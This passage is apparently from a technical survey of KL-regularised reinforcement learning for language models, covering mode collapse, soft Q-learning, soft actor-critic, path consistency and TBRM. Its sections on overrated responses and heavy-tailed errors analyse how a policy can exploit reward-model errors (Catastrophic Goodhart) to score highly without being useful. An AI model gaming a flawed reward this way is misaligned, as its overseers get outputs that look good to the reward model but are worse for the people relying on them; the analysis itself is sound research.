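GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often, at similar accuracy.

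The shape of the target cannot fully explain the collapse, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original odds of 1 to 2. The objective penalizes dropping one of two equally likely correct answers, but only by β log 2, or 0.0014 at β = 0.002, and random variation in training can easily outweigh that. An exact sampler would avoid this kind of collapse but would still reproduce any imbalance in the reference model.

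Results on realistic tasks were more modest. On open-ended chat prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 after MARA with the usual penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA with the reversed penalty reached 4.62. Both MARA versions also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model, but one measure of semantic diversity fell below the original model's level under every method. In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations, with about the same structural variety.

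*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like Korbak and colleagues, attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 then give odds of 10 to 9 at any temperature, and adding a KL penalty mixes this behaviour with the reference model's. This method selects less strongly for good answers, because an answer with reward 0.5 appears half as often as a perfect one, and mediocre answers are usually more numerous.

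Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward groups of responses for differing in meaning. They represent each response as a vector and add to the reward the logarithm of a determinant that shrinks towards zero as the vectors become similar. In a test on travel advice, GRPO ended up recommending the same city repeatedly, while their method produced the widest range of responses. However, their ideal target is a distribution over groups, which a model that draws each response independently can't match exactly because it will sometimes repeat itself.

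### Overrated responses

Suppose the learned reward exceeds the true reward by Δ(x,y), which is negative when the learned reward is too low. This error multiplies a response's weight by exp(Δ/β) relative to the target for the true reward, as accumulated errors in the Q-values do. An error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels when the weights are normalized, so only differences in error affect sampling.

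Overrating a response does more harm than underrating one. If the reward model underrates one good response among many, the policy samples the others instead, but a single overrated response can receive almost all of the probability. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct and score 1, and a worthless text with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² mistakenly scores 1.1. At β = 0.002, the worthless text becomes about 10¹⁰ times as likely as all the correct answers together.

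A checker that only marks answers right or wrong limits the effect of reward errors because no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Wrong answers that pass get the same reward as correct ones, so their odds relative to correct answers are the same as under the reference model. If the reference model gives correct answers 1% of the time and wrong answers that pass 0.01% of the time, about 1% of the passing answers in the target distribution are wrong. On a harder problem, where those rates are 0.0001% and 0.01%, 99% are wrong.

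The exponential weights come from the KL penalty, and other penalties give weights that rise less steeply with reward. Dai and Du derive a family of alternatives in which the weights follow a power law or drop to zero below a cut-off. In one case the weight rises linearly with reward, so a reward error of Δ adds Δ/β to the weight instead of multiplying it by exp(Δ/β). Unlike the KL penalty, such a penalty does not split into one term per token, which the derivation of the soft Bellman equation requires.

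*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the weights, but to make repeated training on the same responses more stable. The bound is meant to limit the change in a response's probability to a fixed fraction per round, so a persistent error still compounds over many rounds. For example, fifty increases of 20% multiply a probability by about 9,000.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a model's outputs where the reward is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

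The proof raises the total probability of all texts whose reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose. Suppose c is 10 and rewards above t have a reference probability of t⁻³. With t = 10,000, the probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 0.001, for a divergence of about 0.02. With t = 1,000,000, the average reward still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the reference probability were e^(−t), the divergence would be nearly 10 at either threshold.

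For language models, the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the learned reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. This part doesn't assume that errors are independent of true quality. It shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. Exact sampling is impossible with such a learned reward, because Z is infinite at every β and the reward-weighted distribution does not exist.

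Actual models have a length limit, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and every finite reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. A bounded reward prevents the extreme outcome, but clipping can introduce errors. Clipping a trading program's rewards, for instance, would remove its incentive to avoid enormous losses.

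They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Strictly, the tails must be thinner than every exponential, because otherwise Z becomes infinite at small β. If both are normally distributed, with variance 1 for the true reward and 0.25 for the error, the target at β = 0.5 raises the average true reward by 2 and the average error by 0.5.

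Even when errors have thin tails, selecting for higher scores can stop improving the true reward if the error depends on the true reward. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. Among responses above a very high score, nearly all come from this middle range and have a large positive error, so the average true reward stops growing as the score threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the middle range.

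To look for heavy tails in practice, they used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about these two models, but 16,000 samples provide little evidence about texts with a probability of 10⁻¹², which can dominate the target at small β. Thin tails also don't show that errors are independent of quality.

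### Errors that the penalty can absorb

The identity J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z also shows when the KL penalty does protect against errors. It holds for any reward, so it holds with the error Δ in the reward's place. Since the divergence is never negative,

E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The average true reward is the average learned reward minus E_π[Δ]. It is therefore at least the penalised score J(π), computed with the learned reward, minus the last term. If that term is small, J(π) is a trustworthy lower bound on true performance. Under heavy-tailed errors the term is infinite and the bound is useless. Kwa and colleagues analyse this case.

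Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for the entropy objective. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the worst average reward over a set of alternative reward functions that are not much lower than the training reward, on average over the states the policy visits. The result therefore covers cases where the training reward overrates answers by a limited amount. It doesn't guarantee near-optimal performance under the true reward, so the policy can still stop sampling good answers that the training reward underrates.

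Temperature determines how much overrating the penalty can offset. Suppose a text with a reference probability of one in a million is overrated by 1 and all other scores are correct. At β = 0.1, the last term in the bound is 0.002. At β = 0.002, it is 0.97, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when rewards range from 0 to 1. Eysenbach and Levine likewise find that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient.

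*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the worst-case reward change for each action. In the notation used here, an adversary lowers the reward by β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), so the actions whose probability training has raised most are penalized most. For whole responses under π*, the reduction equals R − β log Z, which leaves every response with the same reward, β log Z. The policy therefore can't gain reward by changing which responses it samples.

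Protecting a policy against changes in the environment requires a different training reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove this protection for a pessimistic reward, which takes the logarithm of the original reward and adds a bonus for unpredictable next states. In their robot example, a policy trained with the entropy term pushes an object along many routes and often gets past an obstacle added after training, while a deterministic policy almost always hits the obstacle. Language models face such changes only in conversations and when using external tools.

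## Fitting soft Q-values by bootstrapping

Solving the soft Bellman equation exactly would mean visiting every possible state, so a practical learner has to work from the states it reaches. Haarnoja and colleagues built such a learner for simulated robots in 2017 and named it soft Q-learning. Much of the method is needed only because a robot's movements are continuous, but the core loop also works for text.

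### The training loop

A neural network with parameters θ estimates Q_θ(s,a). As the robot acts, the program stores each *transition* in memory: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s'. At every time step it also draws 64 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each,

y = r + γV(s'),

where γ is the discount and V(s') comes from the network's own Q-values in the next state. It then adjusts θ to reduce ½(Q_θ(s,a) − y)². This is called *bootstrapping*, because the learner's own estimate forms part of its training target.

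In the two-token example, suppose the first letter is b and the network estimates Q-values of 1.5 and 0.2 for a and b as the second letter. The correct values are 1.946 and 0. The estimated soft value is log(½e^1.5 + ½e^0.2), about 1.05, so the update pulls the Q-value of the first letter b towards 1.05 instead of the correct 1.386. Once training has corrected the two second-letter estimates, the same update pulls it towards 1.386.

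V(s') is computed with an older copy of the Q-network, called the *target network*. Without it, every update to Q would also move the target. Haarnoja and colleagues found that refreshing the copy too often can destabilise training. In most experiments they froze it for 1,000 time steps and then overwrote it with the current parameters. Other implementations move the copy a small fraction of the way toward the current parameters at every step.

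The memory holds a million transitions, many of them from outdated policies. This *off-policy data* is still valid because the reward and next state depend only on s and a, whichever policy chose a. The formula for V(s') covers all possible next actions, so the robot's own next action doesn't matter. In theory, any data distribution works if it gives every state-action pair a positive probability, but a real memory contains only a tiny fraction of these pairs.

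### Two obstacles with continuous actions

With continuous actions, the soft value contains the integral ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/β) da. This integral has no closed form when Q is a neural network, and approximating it on a grid takes too many evaluations of Q. For a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, ten grid points per dimension would require 10²¹ evaluations in a single state.

Haarnoja and colleagues use *importance sampling* instead. They draw actions from some distribution q and divide each term by its probability density:

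V(s) = β log E_q[exp(Q(s,a)/β)/q(a)].

When q is uniform, most samples miss the actions that dominate the integral. For example, if Q is 1 for 1% of a range of actions with total volume 1, and 0 for the rest, the soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.54. Haarnoja and colleagues use 50 samples per state. About 60% of the time, 50 uniform samples would all miss the good actions and give an estimate of 0. Over many attempts, the estimate averages about 0.25. It is too low on average because it takes the logarithm of a sample average, even though that sample average is unbiased.

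The ideal q is the Boltzmann policy, because the ratio exp(Q/β)/q is then the same for every action and one sample gives V exactly. But evaluating the policy's density requires already knowing V, and drawing an action from the policy is hard for the same reason.

A second network, the sampler, handles the drawing. It takes a state and random noise and outputs an action. The obvious way to train it is to minimise its divergence from the Boltzmann policy, but that requires the density of its outputs, which is unavailable for most architectures. Wang and Liu (2016), in *Learning to Draw Samples*, avoid this with *amortised Stein variational gradient descent*. The method draws a batch of actions from the sampler and computes a direction in which to move each one:

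direction for a_i = average over j of [κ(a_j,a_i) ∇Q(s,a_j) + β ∇κ(a_j,a_i)].

The gradients are with respect to a_j, and κ measures the similarity of two actions, near 1 for close actions and near 0 for distant ones. The first term moves samples towards higher Q-values, and the second pushes nearby samples apart. V drops out of the gradient because it is the same for every action in a state. The method is "amortised" because it trains the sampler's parameters to shift its outputs in these directions, so later draws need only one pass through the network.

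Without the repulsion, the samples would all move to peaks of Q. Haarnoja and colleagues note that their method would then closely resemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains one network to output the action to which a second network assigns the highest value.

The sampler also serves as q in the estimate of V, which does require its density. Haarnoja and colleagues calculate the density from how the network stretches or compresses the noise. This works only if the noise and the action have the same number of dimensions and the mapping between them is locally invertible. The mapping usually isn't invertible early in training, so they suggest starting with uniform samples and switching to the sampler later.

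### What the robot experiments tested

In the simplest task, a point on a plane starts midway between four equally good goals. The trained policy's paths led to all four, whereas DDPG chose one at random and stuck to it. This shows that the sampler can represent several separate good actions in two dimensions. The evidence is a plot of paths and sampled actions, which doesn't measure how closely their frequencies match the Boltzmann policy.

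Two further tasks tested exploration. In one, a swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, plus a large bonus for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Every soft Q-learning run eventually settled on swimming forwards, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. In the other, a four-legged robot had to reach a target through one of two passages that looked alike at first, one of which was blocked. All soft Q-learning runs found the open passage, compared with 60% for DDPG. Both methods also received added random noise to help them explore, so the policy's own randomness was not the only source of variety. The gaps are suggestive, but with ten runs per method, 80% against 100% would be a difference of only two runs.

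The last experiment tested whether a varied policy is a good starting point for learning new skills. Haarnoja and colleagues first rewarded the four-legged robot for speed in any direction, and it learned to run in a different direction each time. They then trained it further in wide, narrow and U-shaped hallways. Over ten runs, it learned faster than a robot trained from scratch with DDPG. Pretraining with DDPG helped little because that robot had learned to run in one arbitrary direction, which was often wrong for the hallway.

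During this second stage, they cut β to 0.001 within 20 rounds of training and gradually removed the sampler's randomness to get a nearly deterministic policy. Variety was useful here as preparation for that final policy. None of the four experiments tests whether the final policy samples in proportion to exponentiated reward, the property that matters for text.

### From a sampler to an actor

The 2017 algorithm's weak point is its dependence on the sampler. V describes how well a perfect Boltzmann policy would do, but the robot acts with an imperfect one. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) say that convergence depends on how well the sampler approximates its target. They also concede that earlier methods of this type generally did no better than DDPG when learning from scratch.

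Their alternative evaluates the policy the robot actually has. With uniform reference probabilities absorbed into the constant, its value is

V^π(s) = E_π[Q^π(s,a) − β log π(a|s)].

One action sampled from π gives an unbiased estimate of this average, without computing an integral or the logarithm of an average. The second step moves π towards the Boltzmann policy of the new Q-values by minimising KL(π‖exp(Q/β)/Z), where Z doesn't affect the gradient. The policy belongs to a family with a known density, such as Gaussians, with a network that outputs their mean and spread. The policy network is called the *actor* and the Q-network is called the *critic*.

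The rearrangement used earlier to derive the Boltzmann policy shows that, for given Q-values, the actor's value is the soft value minus β times the actor's divergence from the Boltzmann policy. Soft actor-critic's targets therefore include the reduction in value caused by imperfect sampling, which soft Q-learning's targets leave out.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved in 2018 that alternating the two steps converges to the best policy in the chosen family when the values are stored in a table and there are finitely many actions. The proof doesn't cover neural networks trained by gradient steps. In the team's simulated-robot tests, soft actor-critic beat DDPG by a wide margin and gave similar results across random seeds.

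The drawback is a less expressive policy. A single Gaussian can't cover four separate goals, so in the point-mass task it would have to pick one or spread itself over the poor actions in between. If the four are equally good and well separated, picking one lowers the objective by only about β log 4, or 1.4β. That matters little for a robot that only has to reach one of the goals, but the policy misses three quarters of the target distribution.

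### Newer ways to sample continuous actions

Ki, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics*, do without the actor. They start from an arbitrary action and repeatedly apply

a ← a + (ε/2) ∇Q(s,a)/β + √ε z,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ε a small step size. The gradient moves the action uphill and the noise keeps it from settling on the peak. With infinitely many infinitely small steps, the result follows the Boltzmann distribution for Q exactly.

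With a practical number of steps, the samples often don't match the distribution defined by Q. In a two-dimensional test with several peaks, lowering the temperature should have concentrated the samples on the highest ones, but it had little effect, and many samples stayed on lower peaks. To fix this, Ki and colleagues train the network to also output smoothed versions of Q, in which nearby peaks merge. Sampling starts on the smoothest version and moves to sharper ones. With this change, the samples reached all four of the best peaks and responded to temperature as expected.

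The smoothing averages Q. Smoothing the Boltzmann distribution itself would require averaging exp(Q/β) over all actions, which is the original intractable integral. The final steps mostly adjust actions within a peak, so the share of samples on each peak may still reflect the smoothed Q-functions.

On nine simulated-robot tasks with five runs each, the plain version had an average normalised score of 63.4, below soft actor-critic's 71.3. The smoothed version scored 95.5, compared with 83.3 for the best competing method, which used a diffusion model as its policy. These scores measure reward, not sampling accuracy. The method also uses ordinary Q-values, which leave out the entropy terms from later steps, so even a perfect sampler would not produce the optimal policy for the entropy objective. Ki and colleagues leave soft Q-values to future work.

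Image generators are a closer parallel to text. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. If each step counts as an action, then, as in text generation, the chosen action determines the next state and the reward arrives only at the end. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes soft Q-learning with a learned value network for this setting. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid such networks because they consider them too unstable to train.

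The soft Q-value of a partly denoised image has the same formula as that of an unfinished text. Kang and colleagues replace the image's soft Q-value with the reward of a single predicted final image. They then adjust each denoising step along the gradient of that reward, minus a KL penalty. This method avoids bootstrapping but requires the reward, or a learned approximation of it, to be differentiable.

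The approximation can be crude. If half of the possible final images have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, the soft Q-value at β = 0.1 is 0.93, while the reward of one predicted image could be almost anything. The predictions are worst at early steps, when the image is mostly noise, so Kang and colleagues discount the reward at those steps and make the predictions with a *consistency model*, a network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one. Language models have no direct equivalent of the predicted image, because averaging several possible endings to a text does not produce a text.

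In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for an aesthetic score that they could query only a limited number of times. Both variants of their method reached 7.87. Two variants of SEIKO, which sends reward gradients back through the whole denoising process, reached 7.80 and 7.49, and PPO with a KL penalty reached 6.63. The methods differed more on a separate measure of whether images still matched their prompts. The two variants of their method scored 1.14 and 1.10, while the other three methods scored between −1.69 and −1.08. Their method's images were also more varied.

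Removing the discount eventually produced higher aesthetic scores but worse prompt matching and less variety. Because the discount weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty at early steps, part of the discount's advantage may come from keeping the model closer to the reference model, not from better soft Q-values.

### When the update equals a policy gradient

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) prove in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that, under certain conditions, learning soft Q-values and adjusting a policy directly by policy gradient give the same expected updates. Their formulation includes a reference policy, so the result applies to the KL-penalised objective.

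The starting point is the Boltzmann policy solved for Q:

Q_θ(s,a) = V_θ(s) + β log(π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

Every change to Q is therefore a change to the policy, to the state's value, or to both. Let KL_t be the divergence of π_θ from π_ref in state s_t, and define the one-step surprise

δ_t = r_t − β KL_t + γV_θ(s_{t+1}) − V_θ(s_t).

Adding up n of these with discounts gives an advantage estimate, A_t = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1)δ_{t+n−1}. The target for Q is y_t = V_θ(s_t) + β KL_t + A_t, which for n = 1 is the familiar r_t + γV_θ(s_{t+1}). Substituting the expression for Q into the gradient of the squared error gives

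E[(β∇log π_θ + ∇V_θ)(β log(π_θ/π_ref) − β KL_t − A_t)].

Two groups of terms vanish on averaging over actions from π_θ. The average of ∇log π_θ is zero, which removes its product with KL_t. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) is KL_t, so these two cancel where they multiply ∇V_θ. What remains is

E[∇Q_θ (Q_θ − y_t)] = −β E[∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) A_t − β∇KL_t] + E[∇½(V_θ(s_t) − V̂_t)²],

where V̂_t = V_θ(s_t) + A_t counts as a constant when taking the gradient. The first expectation on the right is the policy gradient with a KL penalty, and the second is the usual gradient for training a critic.

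The identity requires sampling actions from the current Boltzmann policy and computing targets from the current parameters, then holding those targets fixed during differentiation. Even under these conditions, the gradients match only on average, so they can differ on individual batches. The identity also leaves out how θ affects which states the policy visits. Replaying old actions or using a lagging target network breaks the equivalence. Soft Q-learning on fresh samples is therefore close to a policy-gradient method with a critic, and any large advantage has to come from reusing old data.

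The identity also gives the critic's error a weight of 1/β relative to the other part. At β = 0.01, the weight is 100, whereas Schulman and colleagues normally use 0.5. On Atari games, a weight of 100 made both methods unstable. After Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients to restore the usual weight, the two methods had almost identical learning curves in most games.

*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (2017) makes a weaker claim, that the two approaches give the same result in expectation once trained to optimality. Schulman and colleagues also relate soft Q-learning to the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of an update by the change in action probabilities rather than the change in parameters. If the state values stay fixed and each target moves only a small fraction of the way from the old Q-value to the new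 one, the regression gives a natural gradient step.

### What a finite vocabulary makes easier

Language models avoid both obstacles from robotics because their vocabulary is finite. An exact sum over tokens gives the soft value without importance sampling, and a softmax replaces the sampling network. A softmax can also represent any distribution over tokens, whereas a Gaussian actor is limited to one family of distributions over actions.

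Schulman and colleagues needed to change only one line of an ordinary Q-learning program for Atari, replacing the maximum over next actions with a soft maximum. At β = 0.1, the entropy version seemed slightly better than ordinary Q-learning in two runs per game, but the version with a KL penalty from a uniform policy was worse. The only difference between the two is that the entropy version adds a bonus of β log N per step, where N is the number of actions. In a game with six actions, the bonus is about 0.18. It rewards the agent for prolonging the game, so the apparent gain may have come from the bonus rather than from the soft values.

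Even when V is computed with an exact sum over the vocabulary, it is only as accurate as the learned Q-values. Each stored transition shows the result of one token, but V depends on estimates for every token in the vocabulary, most of which the learner has never tried in that state. Suppose every Q-value should be 0, but the network assigns 1 to a token with a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.05, this error raises V by 0.31, and bootstrapping passes the increase on to the previous token's target.

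Long texts also slow learning. When the reward comes only at the end, the target for every token before the last consists entirely of the network's own estimates. With a frozen target network, information about the reward moves back one token each time that network is refreshed, except where the network generalises between similar texts. For a 500-token response and a refresh every 1,000 updates, the reward could take 500,000 updates to affect the estimates at the prompt. Targets that span several tokens speed this up, but the multi-step target of Schulman and colleagues is correct on average only if the current Boltzmann policy chose the tokens in between.

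## Enforcing consistency over a whole sequence

When the only reward comes at the end, bootstrapping carries it back one token per round of updates. If all values start at zero, the first token's value in a 1,000-token answer stays at zero until round 1,000, even if every round updates the whole table of values.

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) add in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* that such a sparse reward makes bootstrapping less stable. The multi-step target of Schulman and colleagues is faster but needs fresh responses from the current policy.

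### An equation that holds on every path

The remedy starts from the Boltzmann policy. Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) for the token at step t. Under the optimal policy, βℓ_t equals Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t). Replacing Q with r_t + V(s_{t+1}) gives

V(s_t) = r_t − βℓ_t + V(s_{t+1}).

The same equation holds for V(s_{t+1}), and so on until the text ends, where the value is zero. Repeated substitution removes every intermediate value:

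V(s_t) = (r_t + … + r_T) − β(ℓ_t + … + ℓ_T).

In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues derived this property, path consistency, for the entropy objective. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up method, Trust-PCL, extended it to penalties based on relative entropy (KL divergence).

For any policy, the value of a state equals the average of the right-hand side over the policy's responses. For the optimal policy, the right-hand side is the same on every path, however unlikely. In the two-token example, where β is 1, the prompt's soft value is 1.386. The string ba has a reward of 1.946, and the optimal policy raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.4375. The log-ratio is therefore 0.560, and subtracting it from the reward gives 1.386. The string bb has a reward of 0, and its probability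 falls to 0.0625. Its log-ratio is −1.386, so the difference is also 1.386. The unchanged reference model has log-ratios of zero, so its right-hand side equals the reward for each of the four strings and ranges from 0 to 1.946.

Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy and a set of state values are both optimal if they satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action. The equation makes the policy a Boltzmann policy, whose probabilities sum to one only if V(s) is the soft value. A learner can therefore look for the optimum by reducing the difference between the two sides of the equation.

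### Why old data need no correction

A policy gradient is an average over responses from the current model. To use responses from an older model, a program has to multiply each one's contribution by an *importance weight*, which is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so the weights vary enormously. If the current model makes each of 500 tokens 1.02 times as likely as the old model did, the weight is about 20,000, and that response dominates the average over the batch.

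Path consistency needs no importance weights because it contains no average over the policy's choices. At the optimum, the equation holds for every response, whether it came from an old model, a human writer or a random generator. If every response has some chance of appearing in the data and the network can represent the optimum, the minimum squared error is zero whatever the source. If the network can't satisfy every equation at once, the source still matters because it determines which errors count most.

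In the two-token example, the earlier multi-step target is wrong on average when the data come from the reference model. At each step, this target subtracts β times the divergence, which is the log-ratio averaged over the policy's choices. After a first letter b, the divergence under the optimal policy is 0.316, so the target for the value of b is 1.630 if the next letter is a and −0.316 if it is b. Weighted by the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.875 and 0.125, these average to the correct value, 1.386. In data from the reference model, the two letters are equally common, so the average is 0.657. Subtracting the log-ratio of the letter that actually came next, instead of the divergence, gives 1.386 for either letter.

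Ordinary Q-learning has a similar problem with several-step targets. The best reward reachable after b is 1.946, which cannot be inferred from a stored bb with a reward of 0. Nachum and colleagues therefore consider multi-step Q-learning theoretically unsound and present path consistency as the sound version.

### Three squared losses

The loss can be the squared mismatch over one token, a longer stretch of tokens, or the whole response. The following losses are for the case where the only reward, R, comes at the end.

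| Loss | Quantity to square | Squares per response |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | V(s_t) − r_t + βℓ_t − V(s_{t+1}) | one for each token |
| Multi-step, to the end | V(s_t) − R + β(ℓ_t + … + ℓ_T) | one for each starting point |
| Whole-sequence | V(s_1) − R + β(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T) | one |

Suppose the policy in the two-token example still equals the reference model and every soft value is zero. The one-step mismatch for the first letter is then zero, so that letter gets no training signal. The whole-sequence mismatch is −1.386 for aa and ab, −1.946 for ba and 0 for bb, so the first update already affects the first letter.

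Raising V(s_1) to the average reward, 1.180, lowers the mean squared mismatch from 1.91 to 0.52. Only a change in the policy can remove the rest. The remaining mismatches push ba up strongly, aa and ab up slightly, and bb down. At first these pushes make the first letter more likely to be a, because responses starting with a have a higher average reward. Once the model mostly writes a after b, the pushes on the first letter reverse, and training can settle at the correct probability of 0.5. Every token in a response gets the same push, so identifying which token mattered requires comparing responses that share a beginning.

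Nachum and colleagues minimise the mismatch over stretches of fixed length, with one network for the policy and another for the state values. When a stretch yields more reward than the state values predict, the update raises the probability of all its tokens, raises the value of its first state and lowers the value of its last state. A second version, Unified PCL, derives the policy and the state values from one Q-network. When the stretches are one step long, Unified PCL becomes a form of soft Q-learning.

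The experiments covered a random decision tree and seven tasks in which a program copies, reverses or adds strings of symbols. For the string tasks, the method used stretches of ten steps. It did about as well as an actor-critic baseline on the simpler string tasks and clearly better on the harder ones, and it beat a Q-learning baseline throughout. Adding ten expert solutions to the stored data helped considerably on the hardest tasks, without any correction for their origin. Most of the comparisons used five runs per method. The string tasks give a reward for every correct symbol, so they don't test learning from a single reward at the end.

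Guo and colleagues apply the method to text. They combine the one-step loss with the multi-step loss that runs to the end of the response, and compute the state values with a slowly updated copy of the network. The gradient passes only through the log-probability of the observed token. An update that makes this token more likely lowers the logits of all the others in proportion to their probabilities, whereas ordinary Q-learning directly corrects one value out of tens of thousands. The same rule applies to good and bad alternatives, so the update adds no information about how good each one is.

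### The TBRM loss

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), by Yuan and colleagues, keeps only the whole-sequence square and uses one network. The model's logits act as Q-values that have absorbed the reference model, so a logit corresponds to Q/β + log π_ref. In these units, the Bellman residual at step t is

logit(s_t,a_t) − r_t/β − log π_ref(a_t|s_t) − V_θ(s_{t+1}),

where V_θ(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary. At the optimum it equals V(s)/β.

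Older Bellman residual methods square each residual and add up the squares. TBRM adds up the residuals first and squares the total. The difference logit(s_t,a_t) − V_θ(s_t) is log π_θ(a_t|s_t), so the total is

f(y) = logit(s_1,a_1) − R/β − log π_ref(y|x) + Σ_{t≥2} log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

Splitting the first logit into V_θ(s_1) + log π_θ(a_1|s_1) turns the loss for one response into

f(y)² = (V_θ(s_1) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − R/β)².

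Computing the consistency loss for a whole sequence requires the response's probability under two models, its reward, and the prompt's value, which is calculated from the logits at the prompt. Several other methods minimise nearly the same expression but estimate the prompt's value differently, for instance from a group of responses. GFlowNets, a family of samplers, lead to it through a different derivation.

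TBRM also lets V_θ(s_1) change during each update, whereas an iterative method would freeze it at its previous value. Yuan and colleagues construct a case where freezing fails. Two responses earn rewards of 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the network can represent only the uniform policy and the optimal one. If the learner starts at the uniform policy and its value is frozen, the squared residuals sum to 100 for staying there and 173 for switching to the optimal policy, so it never switches. (The published calculation mixes the two units for Q; these figures keep them separate, and the conclusion is the same.) When the value changes with the policy, the optimal policy has a loss of zero. The failure depends on the network having only two possible policies, and a real network could move gradually.

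On fresh samples, TBRM is close to a KL-penalised policy gradient method. The gradient of half the squared residual is f(y) times the gradient of [V_θ(s_1) + log π_θ(y|x)]. Averaged over responses from the current model, the contribution of the log π_θ(y|x) term is exactly the KL-penalised policy gradient divided by −β. The other term trains V_θ(s_1) to predict the reward minus the penalty, like a critic whose only input is the prompt. Yuan and colleagues drew new responses from the current model at every training step, so the gains they report over PPO and GRPO on maths benchmarks don't show whether the method can learn from old data.

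### What a zero residual determines

The target distribution satisfies log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + R/β − log Z(x). Substituting this into the residual gives

f(y) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π*(y|x)) + V_θ(s_1) − log Z(x).

The residual is therefore the log-error in the response's probability plus the error in the prompt's value. If it is zero for every response to a prompt, π_θ is a constant multiple of π*. Both distributions sum to 1, so the constant is 1 and V_θ(s_1) is log Z(x). The next-token probabilities follow from the probabilities of whole responses, so they are correct too.

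The intermediate values can still be wrong. In the two-token example, adding 5 to both logits that follow a first letter b changes neither the probabilities of the next letter nor the loss. But V_θ(b) is now too high by 5, which makes the first residual −5 and the second +5. These errors cancel in the whole-sequence loss, whereas the one-step loss would penalise both. V_θ read directly from the logits of a model trained with TBRM is therefore not a reliable score for unfinished texts.

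The policy itself contains the missing values. Applying path consistency from the prompt to an unfinished text, with no reward yet, gives

V(s_t) = V(s_1) + β(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_{t−1}).

In the example, both models give the first letter b a probability of 0.5, so its log-ratio is zero and the soft value after b equals the prompt's, 1.386. With a trained model, this calculation is accurate only to the extent that π_θ matches π*.

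A zero loss on the training data is a much weaker condition than a zero residual everywhere. If the data contain one response for each prompt, a flexible enough network can leave its policy unchanged and set V_θ(s_1) to R/β for every prompt. The loss is then zero, but the model has learned nothing about how to answer. Training on further responses to the same prompt prevents this, as does having to predict values for prompts the model hasn't memorised. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that TBRM needs only one response per prompt at each step, but their runs were long enough for each prompt to come up five or six times on average.

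### From residuals to performance

The formula for f(y) also shows how a small residual leads to a good policy. Average f over responses from the trained model, then subtract its average over responses from the target distribution. The error in V_θ(s_1) cancels and leaves

E_{π_θ}[f] − E_{π*}[f] = KL(π_θ‖π*) + KL(π*‖π_θ).

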